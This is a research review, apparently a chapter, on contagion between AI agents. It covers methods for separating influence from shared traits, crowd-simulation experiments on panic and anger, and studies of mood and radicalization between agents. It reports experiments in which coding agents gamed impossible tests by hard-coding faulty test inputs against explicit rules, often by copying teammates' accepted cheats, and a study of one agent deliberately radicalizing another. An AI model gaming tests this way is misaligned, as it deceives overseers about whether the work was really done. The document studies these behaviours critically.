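A shared environment, such as the one that made Cam and Sam gain weight in Ogburn's example, is a separate variable in the graph, with arrows to both $Y_j(t-1)$ and $Y_i(t)$. It remains a problem even when links are assigned at random. As Ogburn notes, random assignment prevents students from choosing similar roommates, but the roommates still live in the same place.

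Whatever connects two people can also affect them both afterwards. For example, two students may become friends because they live in the same neighborhood, and the neighborhood keeps affecting them both. Agent teams often work this way, as when an operator puts agents in one chat because they work on the same code. Those agents then encounter the same errors in the code as well as the same messages in the chat.

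### The same graph for AI agents

For AI agents, *X* is the weights, instructions, tools and memory that an agent starts with. *A* is who may read whom, and *Y* is a message or action, such as raising an alarm or cheating on a test. The shared environment includes common logs, common tasks, and updates that change the model behind many agents at once.

The memory that an agent starts with is a trait, but what it saves later may contain things it read from its neighbors. A researcher who compares only agents with the same later memory may therefore remove some of the contagion along with the confounding.

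*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) provides good evidence that agents' traits affect which other agents they follow. The study covered a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a Twitter-like site with about 70,000 chatbots. A language model scored how masculine or feminine each agent's posts sounded in each week. Throughout the year, agents followed others with similar scores more than chance would predict.

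Fadaei and colleagues also tried to separate influence from agents' choice of contacts. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new link by 17.5%. That tendency later disappeared and for a time reversed. Between weeks 33 and 48, agents' scores moved towards the average of the accounts they followed. Fadaei and colleagues interpreted this as influence.

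The researchers accounted for each agent's usual score and for events that affected all agents in the same week, but their analysis would miss a change that affected only some agents, such as those on one model. The site ran several models and switched between versions in about July 2023, outside the researchers' control. That switch came months before the apparent influence, so it is not an obvious explanation, but a smaller change could have produced the same pattern.

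Neighbors can grow more alike over time without any individual changing. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 forums on Moltbook for about 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more similar in 12 forums and less similar in 8. Long-standing members did not converge. Li and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to newcomers who already fitted in and to the earlier departure of agents who did not. The evidence about newcomers comes from their first posts, which weakens it. Agents write each post with the current thread in their context, so a first post may already reflect what the agent has just read.

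Some of what looks like a shared mood may come from agents' own files. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), an analysis of 361,605 Moltbook posts, links agents' existential writing to accurate statements in their contexts about how impermanent they are. Two neighbors that both write about being shut down may each be responding to such a statement rather than to each other.

### Two conditions that make contagion identifiable

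According to Shalizi and Thomas, researchers can block the path through hidden traits by observing either every trait that affects the behavior or every trait that affects who is linked to whom.

On the first platform, the false effect vanishes when we know the agents' instructions and compare agents of the same type, as the first two rows of the table show. Even if we didn't know the instructions, we could remove the effect by linking the agents at random. An agent would then be alarmed 35% of the time whether its neighbor was alarmed or calm, because the neighbor's state would no longer indicate the agent's instructions.

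Experimenters can meet both conditions in a laboratory. They can give all agents the same weights, instructions, tools and starting memory, or assign and record any differences. They can also randomly assign which agents read each other's output. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), for example, compares pairs of agents on the same model with pairs on different models. Experimenters still have to keep the logs and tasks the same across the groups they compare, because neither condition accounts for a shared environment.

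Shalizi and Thomas also assume that one individual's traits affect another only through the behavior that researchers observe. This may be false for agents. An agent with anxious instructions may write messier code as well as alarmed messages, and a teammate may be reacting to the code. Randomly assigning links between agents would not separate the effects of the code and the messages, so it is better to set the neighbor's message directly.

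Someone observing an open platform can usually do none of this. Posts and replies on Moltbook are public, but the agents run on various models and have their own lasting instructions, which outsiders generally can't see. No one randomly assigns what the agents read, either. Ben chaabane and colleagues acknowledge that reply links show association rather than cause, and they call for simulations that vary instructions, models and memory.

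A company that runs its own agents is in a better position, because it can record each agent's full context. But long contexts are almost never identical, so the company will rarely find two agents that differ only in whether a neighbor was alarmed. It has to create that pair by restarting an agent from a saved state.

### Inferring hidden traits from the network

If similar agents link to each other, the pattern of links may reveal unmeasured traits. On the first platform, agents link only to others of their own type. A researcher who could see the whole network and knew there were two types might use the links to work out which agents belong to each type, then compare agents within each one.

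Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, proved that this can work under certain conditions. They assume that each individual has a hidden location $C_i$ in the network that determines the probability of a link to anyone else. The location may be membership of one of several communities, or a point in a space where nearby individuals are more likely to link. Researchers estimate it from the links and add the estimate $\hat C_i$ to the regression:

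$$Y_{i,t+1}=\alpha_0+\alpha_1Y_{i,t}+\beta\sum_j A_{ij}Y_{j,t}+\gamma_0\hat C_i+\eta$$

Here β is the influence of the neighbors and η is everything left over. As the network grows, the estimate of β approaches its true value. If the network is divided into communities, the remaining bias shrinks exponentially with the number of individuals.

Shalizi and McFowland acknowledge that they had to assume a lot. The network must have formed exactly according to one of the two models, and researchers must know which one. They must also know the number of communities or, for the other model, the form of the space and how distance affects links. Any lasting trait that affects behavior must be either fully reflected in the location or unrelated to it. Finally, the effects must add together, so that one does not change the size of another.

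The assumption about traits is especially doubtful for agents. Suppose agents gather in forums by topic, and anxious instructions are more common in a forum about trading than in one about poetry. We could then guess an agent's instructions from its forum, but not reliably. In a small team, such as four coding agents that all read the same chat, every agent is linked to every other, so the links can't show how the agents differ. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extended the method to several networks at once and to nonlinear influence, but still relied on locations inferred from links.

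Another approach, like VanderWeele's analysis of the Framingham results, is to ask how much of an apparent effect hidden traits could explain. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, divides the observed risk ratio by the most that hidden traits could have inflated it. On the first platform, the observed ratio is 53% to 25%, or about 2.08. The researcher has to supply two kinds of number. *R* is how many times higher the risk of alarm is in one hidden type than in another, which is 6 here (60% against 10%). *D* describes how unevenly the types are spread between agents with alarmed neighbors and agents with calm ones. Each group has its own *D*, measured against all linked pairs, and its own correction factor:

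$$\frac{RD}{R+D-1}$$

The true values of *D* are about 1.71 for the alarmed group and 1.63 for the calm one, which give factors of 1.53 and 1.47. Together they could inflate the ratio by a factor of 2.25. Dividing 2.08 by 2.25 gives 0.92, which is below 1, so the data are compatible with no contagion. But a researcher who guessed that the risk differed only twofold between types would get 1.33 and wrongly conclude that alarm had spread. If the types are hidden, the researcher can't determine the right value of *R* from the data.

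Clark applied the method to the US House of Representatives' votes on the 2008 bank rescue, when 58 members switched from no to yes within four days. Votes still appeared to spread between connected members when the method assumed mild hidden similarity, but not when it assumed moderate similarity. The method also assumes that the hidden traits stay fixed between the two observations. If a platform updates the model behind some of its agents during that time, and the researcher doesn't know which ones, the bounds no longer hold.

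## Experiments on panic and anger

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by deciding which agents start out alarmed and what the others can perceive. Durupinar did both in the crowd simulation described earlier. In one scene, panic fell from 60% to 9% of observations when agents could no longer see or hear one another, which is strong evidence of contagion. In another, every agent knew that an alarm was sounding, and a closer analysis did not support the initial evidence of contagion. Two other studies, on sadness and on extreme views, used conversations instead of a crowd.

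### How the simulated crowd works

The crowd has between 10 and 26 agents, depending on the scene. An ordinary crowd simulator does the steering. About every three and a half seconds, each agent goes through the same loop, which Durupinar calls an appraisal:

1. The simulator works out which neighbors the agent can perceive. An agent can see 8 meters ahead and to the sides if nothing is in the way, and it can hear a scream from 20 meters in any direction.
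2. The template turns this into text, for example by counting how many visible neighbors look fearful.
3. A language model reads the text along with the agent's personality, situation, goal, current valence and arousal, and last six memory notes. In most of the experiments this was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast and cheap Google model.
4. The model returns new targets for valence and arousal. It also picks a face, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving, which the neighbors may then perceive.

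Older crowd simulations contain a rule that passes some of one agent's emotion to the next, but this one does not. A scream affects a neighbor only if the model reads about it and returns a score that indicates more alarm. The prompt instructs the model to play a person in a crowd and adds that how much other people's behavior influences this person "is your own call".

Durupinar also tested single appraisals outside the crowd. An agent in a neutral state, with no memories, read a description of a small group that was either calm or alarmed. For an emotionally stable agent, replacing the calm group with the alarmed one lowered valence from 0.08 to −0.20 and raised arousal from 0.00 to 0.37. For a highly neurotic (anxiety-prone) agent, valence fell from −0.13 to −0.60 and arousal rose from 0.25 to 0.80. The answers hardly varied over 40 repetitions. The two groups differed only in their behavior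 and in one extra bystander in the alarmed group, so the test makes the counterfactual comparison in Ogburn's definition for a single step.

Alarm spreads further only if the newly alarmed agent also shows it. When Durupinar gave agents a panicked state in a harmless scene, the emotionally stable agent kept a neutral face every time, while the neurotic one frowned and shielded itself.

### A wave of panic along a line

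The best test of spread took place in a lane 80 meters long, where 26 agents milled about. Four seed agents at one end started in a panic and had very neurotic personalities so that they would keep showing panic. Durupinar left the description of the situation blank, so the agents had no shared reason to panic, such as a fire or alarm.

Over 30 runs, panic spread from the seeds at about one meter per second (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.49), an estimate based only on the agents that panicked. It reached 97% of the agents within 12 meters of the seeds and 69% of those in the next 12 meters, but only 15% of those 48 to 60 meters away. In some runs it covered the whole line, and in others less than a fifth of it.

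Shared context can't easily explain this pattern. All the agents ran on the same model with the same blank situation, and the simulator drew the non-seed agents' personalities at random. Agents near the seeds differed from agents at the far end mainly in what they could perceive.

Durupinar then ran a control in which the agents still screamed, grimaced and waved, but no other agent could perceive these signals. Agents other than the seeds were panicking in 60% of appraisals when all signals could be perceived, and in 9% when none could. The 9% is how often agents in this scene panicked without influence from their neighbors. Both conditions used the same 20 crowds, so differences in personality can't explain the gap.

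The drop is more reliable than the 60% figure. In the earlier 30 runs of the same scene, only 278 of about 660 agents ever panicked, so the size of an outbreak varies a lot between sets of runs. Muting hides calm neighbors as well as alarmed ones, so it measures the effect of perceiving others at all. The single-appraisal test addresses this by comparing an alarmed group with a calm one.

Durupinar repeated the experiment with one channel open at a time to see which signals spread the panic. The third column shows the share of the difference between 60% and 9% that each channel produced alone.

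| What agents could perceive | Appraisals in a panic | Share of full effect | Appraisals with an alarm signal | Panic when a signal was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60% | 100% | | |
| Voice only | 48% | 77% | 53% | 78% |
| Gesture only | 31% | 43% | 31% | 80% |
| Motion only | 17% | 16% | 0% | |
| Face only | 16% | 14% | 7% | 60% |
| Nothing | 9% | 0% | | |

The shares add up to 150%, so the channels partly substitute for one another. Voice had the largest share because it reached the most agents, including those facing away. Agents that perceived a gesture panicked just as often as those that heard a voice. Motion's share was zero because Durupinar counted only fleeing as a motion signal, and no agent saw a neighbor flee. Agents could still see others walking about in agitation.

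Gestures and faces both need a clear view, but gestures spread about three times as much panic. In its written reasons, the model tended to treat a fearful face as somebody's private feeling and a raised arm as evidence of danger ("others shielding suggests a potential threat"), which may explain the difference. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. If they are, much of this panic spread as a mistaken belief about the surroundings rather than simply as a mood adopted from a neighbor.

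### The evacuation and the plaza

The evacuation scene put 24 agents in a building with two exits, and one agent started in a panic. Every agent read in its prompt that an alarm was sounding and that it might be a real emergency, a drill or a false alarm. The agents therefore had a strong shared reason to become alarmed, in addition to any influence they had on one another.

Over the 20 runs, average arousal rose from 0.24 to 0.69 and average valence fell from −0.12 to −0.35. Durupinar tested whether neighbors contributed with a regression of the form

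$$V_i^{t+1}-V_i^{t}=\beta_0+\beta_1 N_i^{t}+\dots$$

where $V_i^t$ is agent *i*'s valence at one appraisal and $N_i^t$ is the share of its neighbors showing alarm at that moment. The dots stand for the agent's own valence and arousal, the local crowding and the share of cheerful neighbors. A second regression did the same for arousal. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was −0.030 for valence and 0.026 for arousal. So if all of an agent's neighbors were alarmed instead of none, its valence fell by an extra 0.030 by the next appraisal. Both estimates were statistically significant, and they stayed the same when Durupinar took account of each agent's distance from the seed.

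However, the regression mixes several comparisons. Some crowds contain more anxious agents by chance, and in those crowds both an agent and its neighbors will be more alarmed. Run fixed effects remove this difference by giving each run its own baseline, so the analysis compares agents and moments only within a run. Alarm also rises for all agents during every run, and a time trend removes the steady part of that rise. The analysis then tests whether an agent became more alarmed just after seeing more alarm than was usual for that run and moment.

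With both additions, the estimates became 0.002 for valence and −0.008 for arousal, neither distinguishable from zero. The apparent influence had come from differences between crowds and from the general rise in alarm.

Durupinar acknowledges this and bases the claim of contagion in the evacuation on two other results. Agents became more alarmed during the runs, and those with alarmed neighbors had an average arousal of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for those with calm neighbors. Neither result is convincing. The agents all knew about the alarm and might have become more aroused without contagion. Alarmed neighbors were also more common late in a run, when all the agents were more aroused, so the second result partly compares late moments with early ones.

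In another set of runs with the same building and alarm but no initially panicked agent, a moderately anxious crowd was still in a panic in 83% of appraisals.

Alarm may still have spread in the building, but the evacuation experiment can't separate contagion from the agents' common reaction. Each agent supplied only about 11 observations per run before it left through an exit. If alarm had spread quickly to the whole crowd, the time trend would have removed some of the real contagion along with the common reaction.

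The plaza results are clearer. Ten agents strolled around a square on an ordinary afternoon, with no alarm and no seed, but now and then one became alarmed anyway. When all of an agent's neighbors were alarmed, its valence fell by 0.095 and its arousal rose by 0.078 by its next appraisal. With run fixed effects and a time trend, the changes shrank to 0.074 and 0.072 but remained statistically significant. Because the square was quiet, an agent had little other reason to become alarmed just after its neighbor did.

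The plaza result rests on few episodes, since agents had neighbors who were alarmed in only 9 of the 20 runs, and nobody assigned who stood next to whom. The crowd as a whole stayed mildly cheerful, so individuals can influence each other without causing collective panic. Collective panic can also arise, as it did in the building, when influence between individuals is too weak to detect.

In a concert scene seeded with one elated agent, neighbors' cheerfulness predicted a rise in an agent's valence but a slight fall in its arousal. The crowd's arousal still climbed from 0.16 to 0.83, which Durupinar attributes to the concert itself.

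### Anxious crowds and angry provocateurs

The unseeded runs in the building were part of a test of personality, in which Durupinar set the crowd's average neuroticism to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of appraisals in a panic was 30%, 83% and 92%, respectively. Visible signs of alarm differed even more, at 4%, 70% and 98%. In the middle group, the share in a panic grew from 10% at the start to 97% halfway through.

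Durupinar attributes this gradual growth to agents alarming each other. That may be right, but agents could also have become more alarmed on their own. Each agent's next prompt includes its own arousal, so an anxious agent that keeps hearing an alarm could grow more anxious without observing anyone else. The muted control would settle this, but it was run only for the line. A regression again linked neighbors' alarm to the agent's next state, but the controls Durupinar lists do not include how neurotic the crowd was. In a neurotic crowd, an agent's neighbors are more alarmed and the agent itself worsens faster, so this shared trait could produce the link without contagion, a problem Shalizi and Thomas warned about.

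To study anger, Durupinar used a scene in which 18 agents had to hurry through a gate 2.4 meters wide. Up to four were provocateurs, who started out angry and had disagreeable personalities. The rest formed either an ordinary crowd or a disagreeable one. The table shows how often agents other than the provocateurs displayed anger or fear.

| Crowd and emotion | No provocateurs | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
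| Disagreeable crowd, anger | 31% | 47% | 54% |
| Disagreeable crowd, fear | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| Ordinary crowd, anger | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| Ordinary crowd, fear | 30% | 34% | 45% |

The experimenter chose the number of provocateurs, so we can tell that they caused the increases. Four provocateurs raised anger by 23 points in the disagreeable crowd but only 6 in the ordinary one, and raised fear by 15 points in both. In the ordinary crowd, then, the provocateurs' anger produced more fear than anger in the other agents. Measuring only valence and arousal would not have shown this, because anger and fear are both unpleasant, high-arousal states.

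Durupinar also made the disagreeable crowd less neurotic, so that provocation would show up as anger instead of anxiety. The crowd's stronger anger may therefore come from either trait or both. Provocateurs can also push and crowd the gate as well as scowl and shout, so the other agents may have reacted to the crush. Even with no provocateur present, almost a third of the disagreeable crowd's appraisals showed anger, which must have come from the gate and the agents' own personalities.

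### How much of the contagion is built in

Durupinar concedes that the setup builds in some influence. Every agent's prompt describes its neighbors' behavior, so it would be surprising if that behavior had no effect. Durupinar therefore presents the pattern of the spread, not its existence, as the finding.

Parts of the pattern also follow from the setup. If agents notice only those nearby, any panic that spreads has to travel along the line. Voice reaches more agents because the simulator is built that way. The wording of the prompt seems to matter less, since deleting the sentence about other people's behavior barely changed the responses in single appraisals.

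The model's role matters more for anyone interested in working agents. The model plays a person in a crowd and picks its reactions from short lists that include a fearful face and a scream. In the stories and reports that language models learn from, people who hear screaming usually become frightened. A coding agent that reads an alarmed message has a different role, so the size of these effects may not carry over.

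But the setup does not guarantee contagion. Durupinar repeated the line experiment 20 times with OpenAI's older model GPT-4o mini, using the same lane and the same four seeds, and no agent besides the seeds panicked in any run. The seeds themselves didn't stay panicked. Their average valence was −0.31, compared with −0.94 under Gemini, and they showed outward alarm in 3% of appraisals, compared with 98%.

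The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o mini resists panic, because the agents other than the seeds never perceived any alarm. In single appraisals, the model reacted to an alarmed group with a valence of −0.49 and an arousal of 0.56, enough to count as panic. Durupinar had relied on anxious personalities to keep the seeds alarmed, but the model gave anxious and stable agents almost the same valence in the alarmed-group scene. If the experimenter had scripted the seeds' screams instead, panic might well have spread.

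### Why an epidemic curve does not prove contagion

Researchers often describe the spread of emotions with models from epidemiology. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* traces the practice back to work on rumors about half a century ago. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), individuals who recover can catch the infection again. If *I* is the fraction of a crowd that is alarmed, the model is

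$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta I(1-I)-\gamma I$$

The first term is new alarm, which arises when alarmed agents meet calm ones, at a rate set by β. The second is recovery, at rate γ. The ratio $R_0=\beta/\gamma$ is the number of others that one alarmed agent would alarm in an otherwise calm crowd before calming down. If $R_0$ is above 1, alarm settles where the two terms are equal:

$$I^*=1-\frac{1}{R_0}$$

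Durupinar fitted this model to 20 runs of a longer evacuation, in which the agents walked to an assembly area outside and stayed there. On average, the alarmed fraction rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell and leveled off at 22% (95% confidence interval 12% to 31%). The median $R_0$ across the runs was 1.4, for which the model predicts a plateau of 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%. This is close to the observed 22%, given that individual runs ended anywhere between 0% and 76%. The SIS model fitted better than the SIR model, in which recovered individuals become immune and the alarm must eventually die out.

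An SIS curve that starts at 5% climbs to its plateau and stays there, so the fit can't reproduce a peak of 47% followed by a fall. The agents' instructions can explain both. They first mention an alarm in the building and then describe the assembly area as safe, and the crowd's level of alarm rises and falls accordingly.

Even the plateau doesn't require contagion. *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* (2010) extends the SIS model to cases in which individuals also become "infected" spontaneously, at a rate *a*:

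$$\frac{dI}{dt}=(\beta I+a)(1-I)-\gamma I$$

If agents have no influence on each other (β = 0), alarm settles at $a/(a+\gamma)$, where *a* is the rate at which calm agents become alarmed by themselves and γ is the rate at which alarmed agents calm down. If *a* is 0.28 times γ, the plateau is 22%, the same as in the simulation. The muted control shows that these agents do sometimes panic by themselves. The plain SIS model leaves out *a*, so it can sustain alarm only through contagion, which requires $R_0$ above 1. It is therefore unsurprising that $R_0$ came out above 1 in 19 of the 20 runs.

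The beginning of the curve could in principle distinguish the two explanations. Contagion starts slowly when few agents are alarmed and then speeds up, while spontaneous alarm grows fastest at the start. But the rise took only 20 seconds, or about six appraisals per agent, and every agent had heard the alarm.

Durupinar also tested for complex contagion by replacing βI with βI<sup>h</sup>, where a value of *h* above 1 would mean that alarm needs a critical mass to spread. The best-fitting value was close to 1, which suggests simple contagion, but only if contagion produced the curve.

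### Sad agents in conversation

Most working agents exchange text and have no faces or voices, so conversations are closer to their situation. *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied eight model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models first read 15 sad news items and filled in psychological questionnaires along the way. Their depression scores rose, peaked after 8 to 11 items and then often declined. Scores for aggression and fear barely changed, so the sad news did not make the models generally more negative.

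Xu and colleagues call the late decline "defensive numbing". They also report that the models lost track of earlier material during the long series, so a simpler explanation is that the sad stories had less effect because the models were no longer using them. To preserve the mood, the researchers rebuilt it from the model's own written account and its questionnaire results. This fits the earlier evidence that an agent's state is held largely in its context.

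They then put agents with such a history into discussions of contentious topics with neutral agents. Groups had either one sad agent and seven neutral ones or the reverse, and some used a single model family while others mixed several. One sad agent had little influence on a neutral majority. When seven sad agents from different families talked with one neutral agent, the neutral agent's tone shifted in every dialogue.

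That result is weaker than it sounds. Each setting had only 14 to 17 dialogues, and Xu and colleagues report no comparison groups in which all eight agents started out neutral. Some topics, such as anxiety about one's appearance, could darken an agent's tone even if no other agent were sad. The difference between one sad agent and seven does suggest influence, since the topics were contentious in both cases. But it doesn't show that agents follow a majority as such, because seven sad agents also write far more sad text than one, and the amount of text might matter more than the number of sources.

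Xu and colleagues also sort model families into "initiators", which tend to pass on a mood, "absorbers", which take it on, and "firewalls", which do neither. These roles are best treated as hypotheses, because the study included so few dialogues. Their finding that groups whose tone converged also produced more biased statements is tentative too, because a heated topic could cause both the convergence and the bias.

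### One agent radicalizing another

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with a proper control. It paired two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. One copy, the target, played one of 3,309 characters based on real people's answers to an American social survey. The other, the influencer, had instructions to make the target's view on some subject more extreme over 30 turns. In the control conversations, the influencer discussed the same subject neutrally.

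Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give. They also asked whether it would go to war over the belief or join a protest that might turn violent. They kept these questions out of the conversation history.

The influencer raised all of these measures relative to the control, even for beliefs that the target had ranked as unimportant, such as that tea is more relaxing than coffee. The effect on violent protest was small for these beliefs and appeared only after about ten turns. Effects were larger when the influencer built on something the target already cared about, such as the value of satisfying work. The gap between important and unimportant beliefs was present from the start and grew during the conversation. Seckin and colleagues explain the early gap by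 the target's existing preferences, but subtracting the control should cancel those out. The later growth is better evidence. A replication with Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, gave similar results.

Because the control had the same model, persona and subject, these differences must come from what the influencer wrote. It is less clear what changed in the target. In its instructions, the influencer felt 100 out of 100 towards supporters and 0 towards opponents, spent 80 hours a week on the belief and would pay $10,000 a month. The neutral influencer felt 50 towards both groups and gave no time or money. The target then answered a questionnaire about the same quantities, so it may have partly repeated figures from the conversation.

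Seckin and colleagues tried to rule out mere agreement or a general drift towards high numbers by asking about other beliefs. Answers about a related belief also became more extreme, while answers about an unrelated one stayed low, which makes a general drift unlikely. But some of the related beliefs nearly restated the target belief. For example, one target belief was that satisfying jobs greatly improve well-being, and its "related" belief was that meaningful work is essential for health and happiness.

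The researchers also compared tactics, including flattery, emotional arousal and criticism of opponents. All of them worked, and none was best on every measure. Criticism of opponents made the target most willing to accept violence, though the influencer sometimes misunderstood the belief and attacked the target's own side. The answers about war depended on how the question was worded, and with an alternative wording the target more often replied that it was an AI, without feelings or money of its own.

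This is evidence that one agent can deliberately make another more extreme, but not that extreme positions spread spontaneously. The researchers told the influencer to hold its extreme position and gave it no other task. In that respect it resembles the panicked seeds in the crowd. But newly panicked agents in the crowd could alarm others, whereas Seckin and colleagues studied only pairs, so the influence ended with the target. A chain of contagion would require the radicalized target to influence a third agent without being told to.

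## Experiments on cheating and other rule-breaking

Experiments on cheating come closer to testing such a chain, and they count what agents do instead of rating how they sound. Vaid ran 17 such experiments, totaling 20,111 agent sessions. Most of the models cheated far more often when there was a record of a teammate cheating successfully. But a sentence about grading made many agents cheat before they had seen anyone else's work.

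### A test that honest code cannot pass

The problems came from ImpossibleBench, a collection of coding problems that each have one test expecting a wrong answer, as if a test of an adding program required 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions forbade agents from changing or bypassing the tests, or writing code tailored to particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't finish the task under these rules was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Each agent had its own copy of the task, where it could read and write files, run the tests and submit its code.

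A typical cheat checks for the faulty test's input and returns the wrong answer needed to pass it. To count the cheats, Vaid ran a detection program on the submissions. Language models then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest, without being told which condition each came from. They counted code as cheating if it named particular test inputs, broke the rules by adjusting a value to pass a test, or modified the test file. They counted a general formula that happened to fit the tests as honest. About a fifth of the flags in the first experiment were false alarms, but after a revision almost none were.

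Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, the main comparison and a predicted range of results. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and the figures below are for Luna unless another model is named.

### Cheating before anyone has seen a cheat

Vaid put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round the record was still empty, yet 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Contagion can't explain the difference, because no agent had seen another's work.

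The acceptance sentence described earlier (code that passes the visible tests will be accepted) caused the cheating, and it also led many lone agents to cheat. Being in a large team made no difference. With an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

In the live teams, a third of the agents broke the same rule at about the same time. The cause was a sentence in their shared context that didn't mention cheating.

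### After a teammate has cheated

In later rounds, the record showed what teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The examples of cheating were not randomly assigned to teams, and the teams worked on 17 different problems. A problem that is easier to cheat on will produce more cheating in every round, even if no agent reads the record. The 4% cheating rate among agents with only honest work on record also looks too low, since 33% cheated when the record was empty. Those agents were probably working on problems that few agents would have cheated on anyway. Honest examples might also have discouraged cheating, but this is less likely because, in another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates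 fail, and none did with an empty record.

Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the record. In one such experiment, only the number of accepted cheats in it differed:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The reliable figures show that a teammate's cheat raised Luna's cheating rate by 52 points, not 90, and raised the rate for GPT-4.1, which seldom cheated otherwise, by 77. A single cheat produced most of the increase in all three models, which fits simple contagion better than complex contagion, although Luna had little room left to cheat more.

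The same effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Pooled over ten comparisons, an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 (95% confidence interval 72 to 197). A different pooling method gave 63. For an agent that would cheat 7% of the time on its own, these ratios correspond to cheating rates of about 90% and 83%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The pooled ratio of 63 excludes models that never cheated in either condition, so it does not describe models in general.

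### Permission or method?

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The accepted label may act as permission, in the way that people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. Or the record may simply supply a method, because it contains code that passes a test which no honest code can pass. Three of the experiments together make it possible to compare the two:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
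|---|---|
| No cheat and no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Acceptance sentence only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Teammate's cheat only | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Cheat labeled accepted | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Unlabeled cheat and acceptance sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Cheat labeled accepted and acceptance sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Small gaps between rows from different experiments mean little, so this comparison relies on the large ones. The cheat alone raised the cheating rate from 6% to 64% with no sign of approval, which supports the method explanation. The sentence alone raised it to 44% without supplying a method. Either one was enough to cause a lot of cheating, and with both, nearly every agent cheated.

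Changing only the label on an identical cheat also had a large effect. The odds of copying were 22 times as high when the cheat was labeled accepted as when it was labeled rejected, labeled accepted but later reversed, or not labeled. Adding one line, which said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating teammate had been penalized, cut copying from 96% to 68%, so copying remained common even after agents read that the cheat had been caught. The mention of a penalty may account for some of the drop.

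In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Permission can hardly explain these cases. An agent can run the tests itself, so it can find out that the trick passes them even if the record labels it "rejected".

Agents may also cheat for a third reason: they are unsure whether the odd test reflects what the user wants. When the record included a note admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for Terra, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna. An accepted submission could lead agents to conclude that the test does reflect what the user wants. The acceptance sentence could have the same effect, since it defines success without specifying whether the rules still apply.

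The agents often mentioned approval in their reasoning, for example "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". As with the crowd agents' stated reasons, approval may not have caused the behavior. The activation probe doesn't show whether it did, because its readings for accepted and unlabeled cheats were too close together, and it was used on a small open model instead of the model in the label experiments.

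The author named in the record mattered much less. All 84 agents copied a cheat that the record attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. The code's actual author made a large difference, with 48 of 84 agents copying cheats written by other agents and only 11 of 84 copying cheats written by the experimenters. In a separate comparison, a chat message from the cheater recommending the approach made almost no difference (53 of 84, against 54 without it). Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but less once the record showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid suggests this is why agents that reported a cheat in a research swarm failed to stop it.

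This still counts as contagion under Ogburn's definition, because one agent's behavior changed what another did. But the agents behaved more like students using a leaked answer key than students giving in to peer pressure. The same code would probably have had much the same effect if it had been credited to anyone else.

### Cheating on the next problem

To test whether agents had picked up a habit of cheating that would outlast the original situation, Vaid gave them a new problem with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty.

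Exposure may have worked indirectly. Most agents that see an accepted cheat then cheat themselves, so by the second problem their context contained their own successful cheat as well as the teammate's. The 70% figure therefore combines the effects of seeing a cheat and of having cheated.

When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents may therefore remove most of the problem, at least if the notes don't describe the trick. Restarting would not help if the fresh agent could still open the old record.

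### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the unlabeled code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In half the designs, the honest agents posted warnings.

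Where they stayed silent, 11% of agents cheated on the first problem in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Across all rounds, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That gap is weaker evidence than the planted records, because nobody controlled which agents had cheating neighbors after the start. Cheating grew more common with every round, so an agent in a late round was more likely both to cheat and to have a neighbor that did. Durupinar's evacuation regression had the same problem, and the apparent influence vanished once the analysis accounted for the general rise. Neighbors also saw some of the same honest code fail, which can lead agents to cheat even when they see no cheating.

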